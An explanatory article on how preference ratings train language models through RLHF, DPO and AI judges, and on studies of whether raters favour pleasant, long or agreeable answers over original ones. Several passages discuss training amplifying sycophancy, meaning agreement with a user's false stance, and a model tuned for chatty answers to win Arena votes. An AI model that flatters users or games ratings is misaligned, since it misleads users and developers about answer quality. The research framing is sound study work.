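# Whether human preference ratings reward agreeableness over novelty, and what follows for training AI on them

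## How preference ratings train language models and what they might reward

A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of several answers from a language model is best, or their score for a single answer. Developers began training language models on such ratings in 2019, and the method became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama chat models were all trained with some version of it. Critics suspect that people prefer answers that are pleasant or agree with them to answers that are original or correct, and that a model trained on their ratings would learn to favour pleasantness and agreement too.

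*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) includes two four-line poems about coffee. A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, wrote the one that opens "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within" and ends by shouting at the brain to wake up. A version of the same model with further training wrote the other, which opens "Rich aroma fills the air / As morning dawns, with coffee's care" and calls the drink a soothing friend. Raters picked the base model's poem as the most original of fifteen and the other as the most pleasant, but they chose a third poem when asked which they preferred.

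Suppose a rater sees only these two poems and must choose the better one. The developer records which poem won, but usually not the rater's reason, which could be rhyme, warmth, familiarity or a dislike of poems that mention neurotransmitters.

### From a rating to a trained model

Before collecting ratings, developers put the base model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. They then generate two or more answers to the same prompt and ask raters to compare them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) explains that raters are asked for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some rating forms use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic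 form used eight points, which left no midpoint for a tie. With either scale, developers commonly reduce the rating to a win and a loss before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The winning answer may still be wrong, because raters only choose the better of the answers they are shown.

People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

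$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the aroma poem scores 1.5 and the adenosine poem 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the aroma poem should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability of that choice. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picks the aroma poem and 1.31 when a rater picks the adenosine poem, so the surprising choice changes the scores more.

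The formula produces the same scores whether individual raters are unsure or the raters disagree with one another. A 73 per cent win rate could come from a hundred people who each waver between the poems, or from 73 who always want the pleasant one and 27 who always want the strange one. Those 27 might be the ones who read poetry. Lambert makes the more general complaint that a reward model reduces preferences with many dimensions to one number.

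Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called PPO, which limits the size of each update) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

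The prompt is $x$, the answer is $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and the KL coefficient β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy and may give high scores to bad answers that are very different from the texts raters compared.

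In an idealised setting the objective has an exact solution, from which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start their analysis (they write β for the inverse of the coefficient, so their large β is a small one here):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score. If the starting model writes the two coffee poems equally often and β is 1, the trained model writes the aroma poem 73 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. If β is 0.25, it writes that poem 98 per cent of the time. A moderate preference among raters can therefore lead a model to produce the preferred kind of answer almost every time.

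Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so that term cancels. Developers can then put the model's own probabilities into the formula and train directly on the compared pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, likens this to a classification task.

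Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, leaving both models unchanged. With N = 16, the chance that the returned answer is in the best-scoring tenth of what the model would write is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. Raising N has roughly the same effect as lowering β, since both select more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

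### Who gives the ratings now

Paid annotators still do much of the work in RLHF, but no longer all of it. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with ratings arriving in weekly batches. Annotators work from long written instructions, and he lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. Rating answers in mathematics and programming requires people with the relevant skills, and laboratories have to book them weeks ahead.

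Ordinary users also rate answers. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked them to pick one, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the public site Arena collects votes between models. Some companies train on these ratings, while others use them only for evaluation. Unlike an annotator, a user wrote the prompt and holds any opinion expressed in it, which bears directly on whether ratings reward agreement. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding sycophancy.

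A large share of "preference data" now comes from AI judges, language models that compare or score answers. Price explains much of this. By Lambert's figures, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Song adds that human raters often disagree so much on complex reasoning and coding that their ratings teach a model little. The practice took off in 2022 with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model chose between two answers according to a written principle. More recently, developers have had models grade answers against a rubric, a checklist written for a single prompt. One prompt that Lambert reprints asks the model to act as a museum curator and suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Half the items in its rubric are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, but the rubric also gives credit for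 engaging language and an air of intrigue. Written criteria can evidently reward pleasantness, as a rater's taste can.

Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that nobody outside them knows how much their latest models rely on human ratings and how much on AI ratings. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) similarly defines an AI judge as biased wherever its probability of preferring one answer differs from the human probability. This definition is sensible for reducing annotation costs, but it can't help show whether human preferences are themselves biased, because it treats them as correct. Yet Lambert also warns that human comparisons reward sycophancy, length and formatting,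 and that an answer's opening words can have a disproportionate influence on the choice. If people do favor agreeable answers, collecting more of their ratings will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it.

AI judges have their own biases. Song's survey lists preferences for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for the output of the judge's own model family. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares what AI judges associate with engaging answers to real users' engagement on online platforms. The AI preferences were consistent with one another but did not reliably carry over to real answers, and the judges may have given too much weight to explicitly logical presentation. So a finding about human raters applies to a model trained on AI ratings only if the AI judge has the same preference as the human raters.

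### What a rating might reward besides quality

"Agreeable" can mean pleasant or in agreement, and a text can be one without the other. Pleasantness is how enjoyable raters find a text to read, and it is measured by asking them about that alone. Agreement is a relation between an answer and the view of the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues define it as a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly an answer endorses the stance that the prompt conveys. The stance can be implicit, as when someone asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. The measure doesn't depend on whether the stance is true. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false stance, though other researchers also use the word for flattery and for uncritical emotional support. The aroma poem is pleasant but takes no side on anything. A gentle correction of a user's arithmetic is pleasant but disagrees, while a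 curt "yes, correct" agrees but gives little pleasure.

A third candidate is typicality, which is how probable a text is according to a base model and serves as a measure of how familiar the text will seem. The base model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities over the length of the text, since otherwise every long text would count as unusual. A line about rich aroma filling the air presumably scores high on this measure, while one about being kicked inside the synapses scores low.

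Preference ratings might also reward length and a confident tone. Length is easy to measure, and longer answers often contain more information, so some of the reward for length may be deserved. Confidence is harder to measure, and a rater who cannot check a claim may mistake a confident tone for knowledge.

These qualities all overlap in ordinary answers. Familiar phrasing is easy to read and therefore often pleasant, and agreeing with someone tends to sound confident. Separating their effects takes more than records of which answers raters preferred. It requires an experiment that varies one quality at a time or a statistical analysis that holds the others fixed.

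People often confuse novelty with diversity. Novelty, or originality, is how far a single text departs from what its readers have seen before. Researchers measure it by asking raters how original a text is, or from low typicality, which is a rough guide at best because gibberish is improbable too. Diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. Researchers measure it by drawing many answers and comparing them, for instance by counting distinct phrases or computing how far apart their meanings are. The aroma poem is one of five coffee poems from a model whose answers show low diversity. Three of the five open with the same line, and the other two share a different one. All five poems in that model's set on sleep begin with the word "Softly". But a model that wrote the adenosine poem every time anyone mentioned coffee would have no diversity, and each reader would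 still find the poem original. A model that produced a thousand different clichés would be diverse but never novel. "Mode collapse", the usual term for the narrowing of a model's answers to a few likely ones, is a loss of diversity that may or may not come with a loss of novelty.

### The claim as three questions

An answer can be agreeable because it is pleasant or because it sides with the reader. Whether raters favour pleasant answers and whether they favour answers that side with the reader are separate questions, since evidence for one is little help in judging the other.

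Training on preference ratings can reduce novelty whether raters dislike it or are indifferent to it. If they dislike it, they score novel answers lower than equally good familiar ones, and training steers the model away from novel answers. If they are indifferent, novelty can still decline as a by-product, because original texts happen to be less pleasant or because training narrows the model's range. A developer could address indifference by adding a separate rating for originality and rewarding it, but would have to overrule the raters if they dislike novelty.

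Training may not turn either tendency into changed behaviour. The reward model may fail to pick up the raters' taste, a large β may hold the model close to where it started, or training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may outweigh its influence. If the finished chatbot is bland, the blandness may also come from the example answers it imitated during supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training. Attributing the blandness to the ratings requires comparing the same model just before and just after the preference stage. The coffee poems don't allow this comparison, because the further-trained models in that contest had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

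## Experiments that score originality, pleasantness and preference separately

The two coffee poems come from a larger experiment in which West and Potts had raters judge originality, pleasantness and preference separately. Before the poetry contests, they tested the same models on random numbers and simple games.

### Twelve poetry contests

The poems came from three models with 70 billion parameters each: the Llama 3.1 base model and two further-trained versions of it, Llama-Instruct, which is Meta's own chat version, and Tulu, which was trained with an openly published recipe. West and Potts took five random four-line poems from each model on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). Paid participants recruited through Prolific saw two poems at a time and answered one question about them. Each question was run as a separate task to avoid leading the raters. With four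 topics and three questions, there were twelve sets of 60 comparisons, 720 in all. West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley-Terry model to produce a ranking from each set.

| Contests won | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

West and Potts also compared the rankings with each other, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Averaged over the four topics, preference correlated 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The base model had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models, although one of its poems won a preference contest. West and Potts suggest that the raters' desire for pleasantness may explain why models with preference training write more pleasant but less original poems.

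Even here, pleasantness only loosely predicts preference. Squaring the correlation of 0.34 gives about 0.12, so pleasantness accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the preference ranks. For sleep, as for coffee, the most pleasant poem was not the preferred one. The two winning sleep poems both came from Llama-Instruct and are hard to tell apart. One begins "Softly falls the evening night" and the other "Softly darkness falls at night".

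### What a correlation of −0.08 can support

The near-zero correlation means that a poem's originality barely predicts how much raters will like it. If raters disliked originality, the correlation should be clearly negative. Taken at face value, the contests show that raters did not reward originality, but not that they penalized it.

The correlation with originality is also imprecise. With sixty comparisons among fifteen poems, each poem appeared eight times on average, and at least 45 of the 105 possible pairs were never compared. The standard error of a rank correlation over fifteen items is about 0.27, and averaging four contests reduces it to about 0.13. By that rough calculation, the true correlation could be between −0.34 and 0.18, so raters may moderately dislike originality or mildly like it. The correlation with pleasantness is more clearly positive, with a range of about 0.08 to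 0.60.

A bigger problem is that the base model's poems may simply be worse. One of its sleep poems ends with dreams that "are waiting to be slept", and another asks to be taught "to fruit". Raters who marked these down may have been objecting to the grammar. Suppose that originality and pleasantness correlated at −0.4 across the poems, which is plausible when the base model won every originality contest and no pleasantness contest. The correlation between originality and preference, holding pleasantness fixed, would then be

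$$\frac{-0.08 - (0.34)(-0.4)}{\sqrt{(1-0.34^2)(1-0.4^2)}} \approx 0.06$$

If the correlation between originality and pleasantness is below about −0.24, the association between originality and preference changes from negative to positive when pleasantness is held constant. Raters could therefore slightly prefer the more original of two equally pleasant poems and still produce the published averages.

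It's also unclear what the raters took "original" to mean. They may have been judging which poem differed most from the others, since ten of the fifteen poems in every contest came from the two further-trained models. The winner for originality on the topic of sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power". The language is that of a nineteenth-century hymn, but it stands out next to several poems that all open with "Softly".

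Finally, four-line poems about coffee are short and fairly undemanding, and people who want them to be cheerful may want something different from a novel or a research idea.

By contrast, a study of short Persian texts found that originality and appeal tended to rise together. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 texts about hope, despair, longing, love and friendship, half by human authors and half by GPT-3.5. Originality correlated 0.56 with attractiveness, defined as aesthetic appeal and how engaging the text was. That is much stronger than any correlation in the poetry contests, but the same five people scored all six qualities of every text. Readers who like a text tend to score it higher on every quality (psychologists call this a halo effect), and averaging five such readers' scores doesn't remove the effect. West and Potts avoided much of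 this problem by separating the tasks. The Persian result still shows that readers don't always experience originality and appeal as opposites.

### Unusual wording that makes sense

Any study of novelty has to distinguish original phrases from mistakes. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers to closely read passages of about 400 words. Fifty passages came from New Yorker fiction, and the open models OLMo and OLMo-2 wrote another fifty from summaries of the same stories. For each highlighted phrase, the writers answered whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel. The researchers counted a phrase as creative only if all three answers were yes, following the usual definition in psychology, which requires a creative product to be appropriate as well as new.

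They then compared these judgements with a mechanical measure of novelty, based on how rarely a phrase's word sequences occur in the models' training data. An increase of one standard deviation in unusualness roughly doubled the odds that a writer judged the phrase creative (an odds ratio of 1.96, where odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening). Yet about 91 per cent of the most unusual quarter of phrases were not judged creative. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was not judged creative because it did not fit its context. A human author's phrase, "Even when you're here, you're not here", was judged creative, although its word sequences are very ordinary.

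Unusual wording was less likely than ordinary wording to fit its context in the passages by OLMo and OLMo-2, but not in the human passages. This supports the worry about the poems that a language model's unusual choices are more often mistakes, so a rater may mark them down without disliking novelty.

Saakyan and colleagues tested preference on separate data, in which three expert writers had compared pairs of imitations of famous authors, one by a trained human writer and one by a language model. GPT-5, given a few annotated examples, identified the novel phrases in each text. The novelty score was the number of these phrases divided by the number of words. The experts tended to prefer the text with the higher score (odds ratio 1.88, p = 0.014). At that ratio, a one-unit advantage in the score would raise a text's chance of being preferred from 50 to 65 per cent.

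"Novel" had a different meaning in the poetry contests, so this result doesn't directly contradict them. Only 3 per cent of the "novel" marks from the professional writers whose examples guided GPT-5 fell on phrases that made no sense alone, and 5 per cent on phrases that didn't fit the context, so the novelty they marked was mostly successful. West and Potts's raters could call a clumsy poem the most original and still prefer another.

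The odds ratio of 1.88 also has two weaknesses. GPT-5 matched the writers' choices of novel phrases only moderately, with an F1 score of about 41 out of 100, compared with about 10 for random picks (F1 combines the share of the writers' phrases it found and the share of its own picks that were right). The more serious weakness is that each pair contained one human text and one machine text. The odds of being judged creative were about twice as high for human phrases as for GPT-5's, so the novelty score may partly have reflected which text was human, and experts could have preferred the human texts for other reasons.

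Saakyan and colleagues ran the same AI judge on 450 votes by ordinary users of Arena. The association with novelty was smaller than among experts and borderline significant, but still positive (odds ratio 1.24, p = 0.054). The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, because both estimates have wide margins and are only about one and a half standard errors apart. The texts also differed, since Arena voters compared two AI answers to all sorts of prompts. Testing whether expertise changes the taste for novelty would require both groups to read the same texts.

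### Experts and general readers on the same texts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had expert writers and general readers judge the same texts. They asked 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, received the same instructions and sample excerpts. A second round compared the human texts with the output of 30 versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the complete books of one living author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better-written text in each pair without knowing who wrote it, and no writer judged their own work.

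| Odds ratio for writing quality (above 1 favours AI) | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted chatbots | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's books | 1.87 | 5.42 |

These ratios compare the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human text, which makes the differences look larger than they are. For the fine-tuned models, 1.87 means the AI text won 58 per cent of the time, and 5.42 means it won 70 per cent. (The 1.87 here is unrelated to the 1.88 in *Death of the Novel(ty)*.) Even allowing for this, the preference reversed for prompted chatbots. Experts strongly preferred the human text, while general readers mildly preferred the AI text, although both groups judged the same texts.

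Nobody in this experiment rated originality, but the analysis of clichés provides indirect evidence about it. Among MFA-trained readers, the more confidently an AI-detection program flagged a text, the less likely they were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that relation. General readers were much less sensitive to machine-sounding text, so training a model on their choices would do little to discourage clichés.

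General readers seem able to enjoy a distinctive voice when the writing is otherwise good. Fine-tuning removed much of the stale style from the AI texts, and the texts gained ground with general readers. They would have been expected to lose ground if those readers had enjoyed the clichés. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different authors and models, and a good imitation of Margaret Atwood is hardly original in the full sense.

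Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that the expert panel and 131 lay judges wrote for their choices. Lay judges wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, often noting that a text was "easier to follow", while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner life of the characters. The experts chose the human text in 82.7 per cent of comparisons with prompted chatbots, but chose the AI text in 62 per cent of comparisons after the models were fine-tuned. The expert data appear to be the same as in the 2025 paper, so these results can't count as an independent replication.

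The general readers also agreed little with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted texts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts. The public's mild preference for AI prose is therefore an average over people who mostly want different things. The experts had similar training, and people like them wrote the human texts, so they may have agreed partly because they recognised the house style of American writing programmes as quality.

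Other evidence on general readers mostly agrees. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which readers rated AI poems above human ones for rhythm and beauty, which are close to pleasantness. Those readers guessed authorship correctly only 46.6 per cent of the time.

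Expertise may not fully explain why studies disagree, because the texts that readers judged also differed. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) pooled five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The share of comparisons won by AI ranged from 58 per cent among business students to 2 per cent among critics and professional writers. But the business students compared a small model's film synopses with synopses by average writers, while the critics compared AI stories with stories from the New Yorker.

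Marco and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would score higher. The classifiers used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, emotional variation and predictability to a language model. The researchers then grouped readers by how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Most lay readers fell into a group where readability and sentence structure mattered, and most experts into one where thematic variety, rhetoric and shifts of sentiment did. Predictability mattered about equally in both groups, which is evidence against the idea that only experts respond to it. But the groups may still differ in whether they like predictable texts, because the analysis measured how much each feature mattered to a reader and not whether the reader preferred more or less of it.

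### Words that raters favour, and one they may not

All of these studies compare whole texts that differ in dozens of ways. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to vary little except word choice. They had the base and chat versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts and listed the words that the chat version used more often. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the chat version. "Underscore", "reliance" and "generalizability" were also high on the list.

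Juzek and Ward then had the chat version write hundreds of variants of the same abstracts and discarded any that contained notorious chatbot words such as "delve". They chose 30 pairs matched for content and length, in which one abstract had many of the listed words and the other had few. Companies often hire raters in the Global South, so they recruited 400 participants from countries there where English is an official or widely used language, nine-tenths of them from Africa. They excluded 46.8 per cent of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. The raters chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4 per cent of the time.

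Juzek and Ward report the 52.4 per cent preference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to twenty. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and report a z value of 33 for the average of 0.524. That z value tests whether the average differs from zero, but indifferent raters would average 0.5. The implied standard error is about 0.016, so 0.524 is only one and a half standard errors above 0.5. The preference may well be real, and Juzek and Ward's theory requires only a small one, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than the reported significance suggests.

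By contrast, raters chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5 per cent for the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that raters may have noticed the word, as many readers notice "delve". If so, raters favour a style only when they do not notice it.

The base model hardly ever writes most of these words, so they are unusual by the measure of typicality, and the experiment does not show a taste for the familiar. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar material take certain words as a sign of quality. A learned-sounding word can be such a sign because it is a little rare.

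### Why people like the familiar, and when they don't

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, showed people nonsense words, invented characters resembling Chinese, and photographs of strangers, each up to 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they judged it. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, pooled more than 200 experiments of this kind and found a modest average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, found that liking rises with repetition at first and later falls. Readers could plausibly have seen a word in so many chatbot answers that they now like it less, which would fit the reversal for "nuanced".

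One explanation for the effect is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) found that people liked simple images more when they were easier to perceive, for instance when a shape contrasted more with its background. The lay judges who praised prose for being "easier to follow" may have been responding to something similar. But findings about shapes may not apply to stories, because a reader can be bored by an easy text and enjoy working out a hard one.

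Research proposals are a better match for the judgements that matter in science, and a penalty for novelty does appear there. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 medical grant proposals to each of 142 researchers, for 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by how unusual a proposal's combinations of subject keywords were, and highly novel proposals received lower scores. The reviewers were experts, so expertise alone evidently doesn't make people favour novelty. Random assignment kept reviewers from choosing proposals that suited them, but nobody can assign novelty at random, and the most novel proposals may have had other faults.

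Journals show the opposite pattern. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference lists. The more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted. The two studies measure novelty differently, but their reviewers also had different information. A grant reviewer has to guess whether an unfamiliar idea will work, while a journal reviewer can see the finished results. If that uncertainty is why novel proposals score lower, then raters should be hardest on novelty where they cannot check an answer, and a four-line poem is a poor test for this penalty because raters can see all of what they are judging.

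## What large collections of ratings and votes reward

Most of the experiments on poems, stories and abstracts rest on a few hundred or a few thousand judgements of texts that researchers chose. Much larger collections contain people's ratings of chatbot answers to their own questions, and these look more like the data that developers train on. But nobody deliberately varied the answers' length, tone or originality, so researchers must infer afterwards which qualities influenced the ratings.

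### Working backwards from a score

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, suits this purpose because each participant scored several answers to the same prompt. At the start of a conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers, scored by 1,396 crowdworkers who typically held six conversations each.

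Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of every answer without looking at the scores. They then fitted this equation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \text{error}$$

Each $x_k$ is a feature, such as length, and $\beta_k$ is its weight. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of moths, and scores one answer 80 and another 50. The conversation term removes whatever affects both scores equally, including how easy the question is and how generously this person scores. The model term removes the average advantage of a better model, so that its general quality isn't attributed to its habits. The last term removes the effect of the answer's place on the screen.

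The weights can still be misleading, because each one combines the raters' preference for a feature with their preference for anything unmeasured that tends to come with it. For example, the 80-point answer may be longer because it mentions cedar wood and putting jumpers in the freezer. The regression includes word count but not the number of useful suggestions, so a preference for those suggestions would be counted as a preference for length.

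### Length, lists and refusals

| Feature of the answer | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | 0.83 |
| Phrases marking several viewpoints | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.19 |
| Praise or validation phrases | 0.09 |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 |
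| Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Density of names and numbers | −0.51 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

A standard deviation here is the typical spread among answers to one prompt. Length has the largest weight, at 5.56 points, but that is only about a tenth of the usual 52-point gap between a participant's best and worst answers in a conversation. The model and the screen position together explain 19.5 per cent of the variation in scores within conversations, and adding all twelve features raises this to 25.6 per cent. The rest comes from chance or from qualities the analysis didn't measure.

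The weight that PRISM participants gave to length seems to reflect a wish for fuller answers rather than a taste for padding. Half the answers had 57 words or fewer, because the dataset's creators capped their length, and going from 40 words to 80 is more likely to add useful detail than going from 400 to 800. Chen and colleagues searched the participants' written comments and found that 24 per cent had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7 per cent had asked for something shorter. Both figures are too low because the search missed most indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight in their scores, as one would expect if they were rewarding something they wanted.

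People differed a good deal in how much they favored longer answers. On a common scale for everyone's scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven would prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn the average weight and favor longer answers for those people too.

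In later turns of the conversations, participants scored two answers from the same model, which allows a stricter comparison. The longer answer still did better, but the weight fell to 1.84. Some of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between models that a single constant per model doesn't remove, such as a model writing more on subjects it knows well.

Refusals lowered an answer's score by about two points, somewhat less in conversations about controversial topics, while phrases urging caution did not lower it. Participants seem to have minded "I cannot provide" more than "consult a professional", which might be useful to developers training a model to be careful.

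### A model tuned for votes

Length also matters on Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. In 2024 its operators added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model used for the ranking, to separate style from substance. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect, and several AI models changed rank after the adjustment.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for its new model Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the score, with answers that were long, chatty and full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower when Arena's operators added it. They published about 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference, and updated their rules for developers. Later that spring they made the style-adjusted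 ranking the default.

The episode suggests that a developer can raise a model's vote share by tuning for votes. It doesn't show which quality attracted the votes, because length, tone and emoji all changed together. The adjustment also corrects only for the style features it includes, so it would miss flattery written in plain paragraphs of ordinary length.

### What people say they want, and where creativity stands

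Before their conversations, PRISM participants scored how important various qualities of an answer were to them. After each conversation, they scored how strongly their chosen answer showed seven of those qualities and how much each had mattered to their choice. The averages, out of 100, were as follows.

| Quality | Stated importance | Reason for choosing | Performance of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
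| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Well-written and coherent | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

Creativity comes sixth of seven as a stated priority and last as a reason for choosing an answer. It may have come last because the models of 2023 offered little of it, rather than because people care little for originality. Participants rated their chosen answers lower for creativity than for any other quality on the list. When they did find an answer creative, they tended to give creativity as a reason for choosing it, and this link was among the strongest for any quality. The conversations were also poorly suited to testing whether people value creativity, since about 60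 per cent were about the participant's values or a controversial subject, and few people want an inspiring answer on such topics. In addition, "creative and inspiring" doesn't mean quite the same as original.

Reflecting the participant's own values was the only quality that scored higher as a reason than as a priority. Part of this rise is an artefact, because Chen and colleagues left out cases where participants marked a reason as not applicable. Experiments that vary whether an answer agrees with the user are a better test of whether people prefer answers that reflect their own values.

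Chen and colleagues expected people to reward the qualities they had called important, but found no clear sign that they did. Participants who ranked a quality one standard deviation higher gave the matching text feature only 0.09 points more weight on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, most of the features were poor measures of the qualities. They measured creativity by variety of vocabulary, which had almost no connection with whether participants found an answer creative. Participants were slightly more likely to find an answer creative if it was full of lists and headings than if it had a rich vocabulary. The near-zero weight on vocabulary in the regression is therefore not evidence that raters are indifferent to creativity.

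The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured each quality by what other participants thought of the model that wrote the answer. People who ranked a quality higher then gave better scores to models with a reputation for it, by 0.93 points on average. Pairing each priority with the reputation for a different quality removed the effect, so a general liking for good models doesn't explain it. But for creativity the estimate was only 0.31, with a standard error of 0.30, so people who said they valued creativity may have rewarded it a little or not at all.

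This matters if the remedy is to ask users what they want and train on their answers. In a test on conversations held back from the analysis, a model with no personal information ranked 65.8 per cent of answer pairs correctly. Adding participants' stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding their comments about length and formatting raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better general-purpose prediction method, also without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

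### Does warmth earn a higher score?

PRISM shows little sign that raters simply prefer pleasant answers. Positive sentiment earned only 0.19 points and validation phrases only 0.09. The validation phrases include "great question", "you are right" and "thank you for sharing", which people often complain about in chatbots. Matching phrases is a crude way to detect flattery, and the list also includes the harmless "I am happy to". Still, a strong general preference for compliments should have shown up in 29,347 answers.

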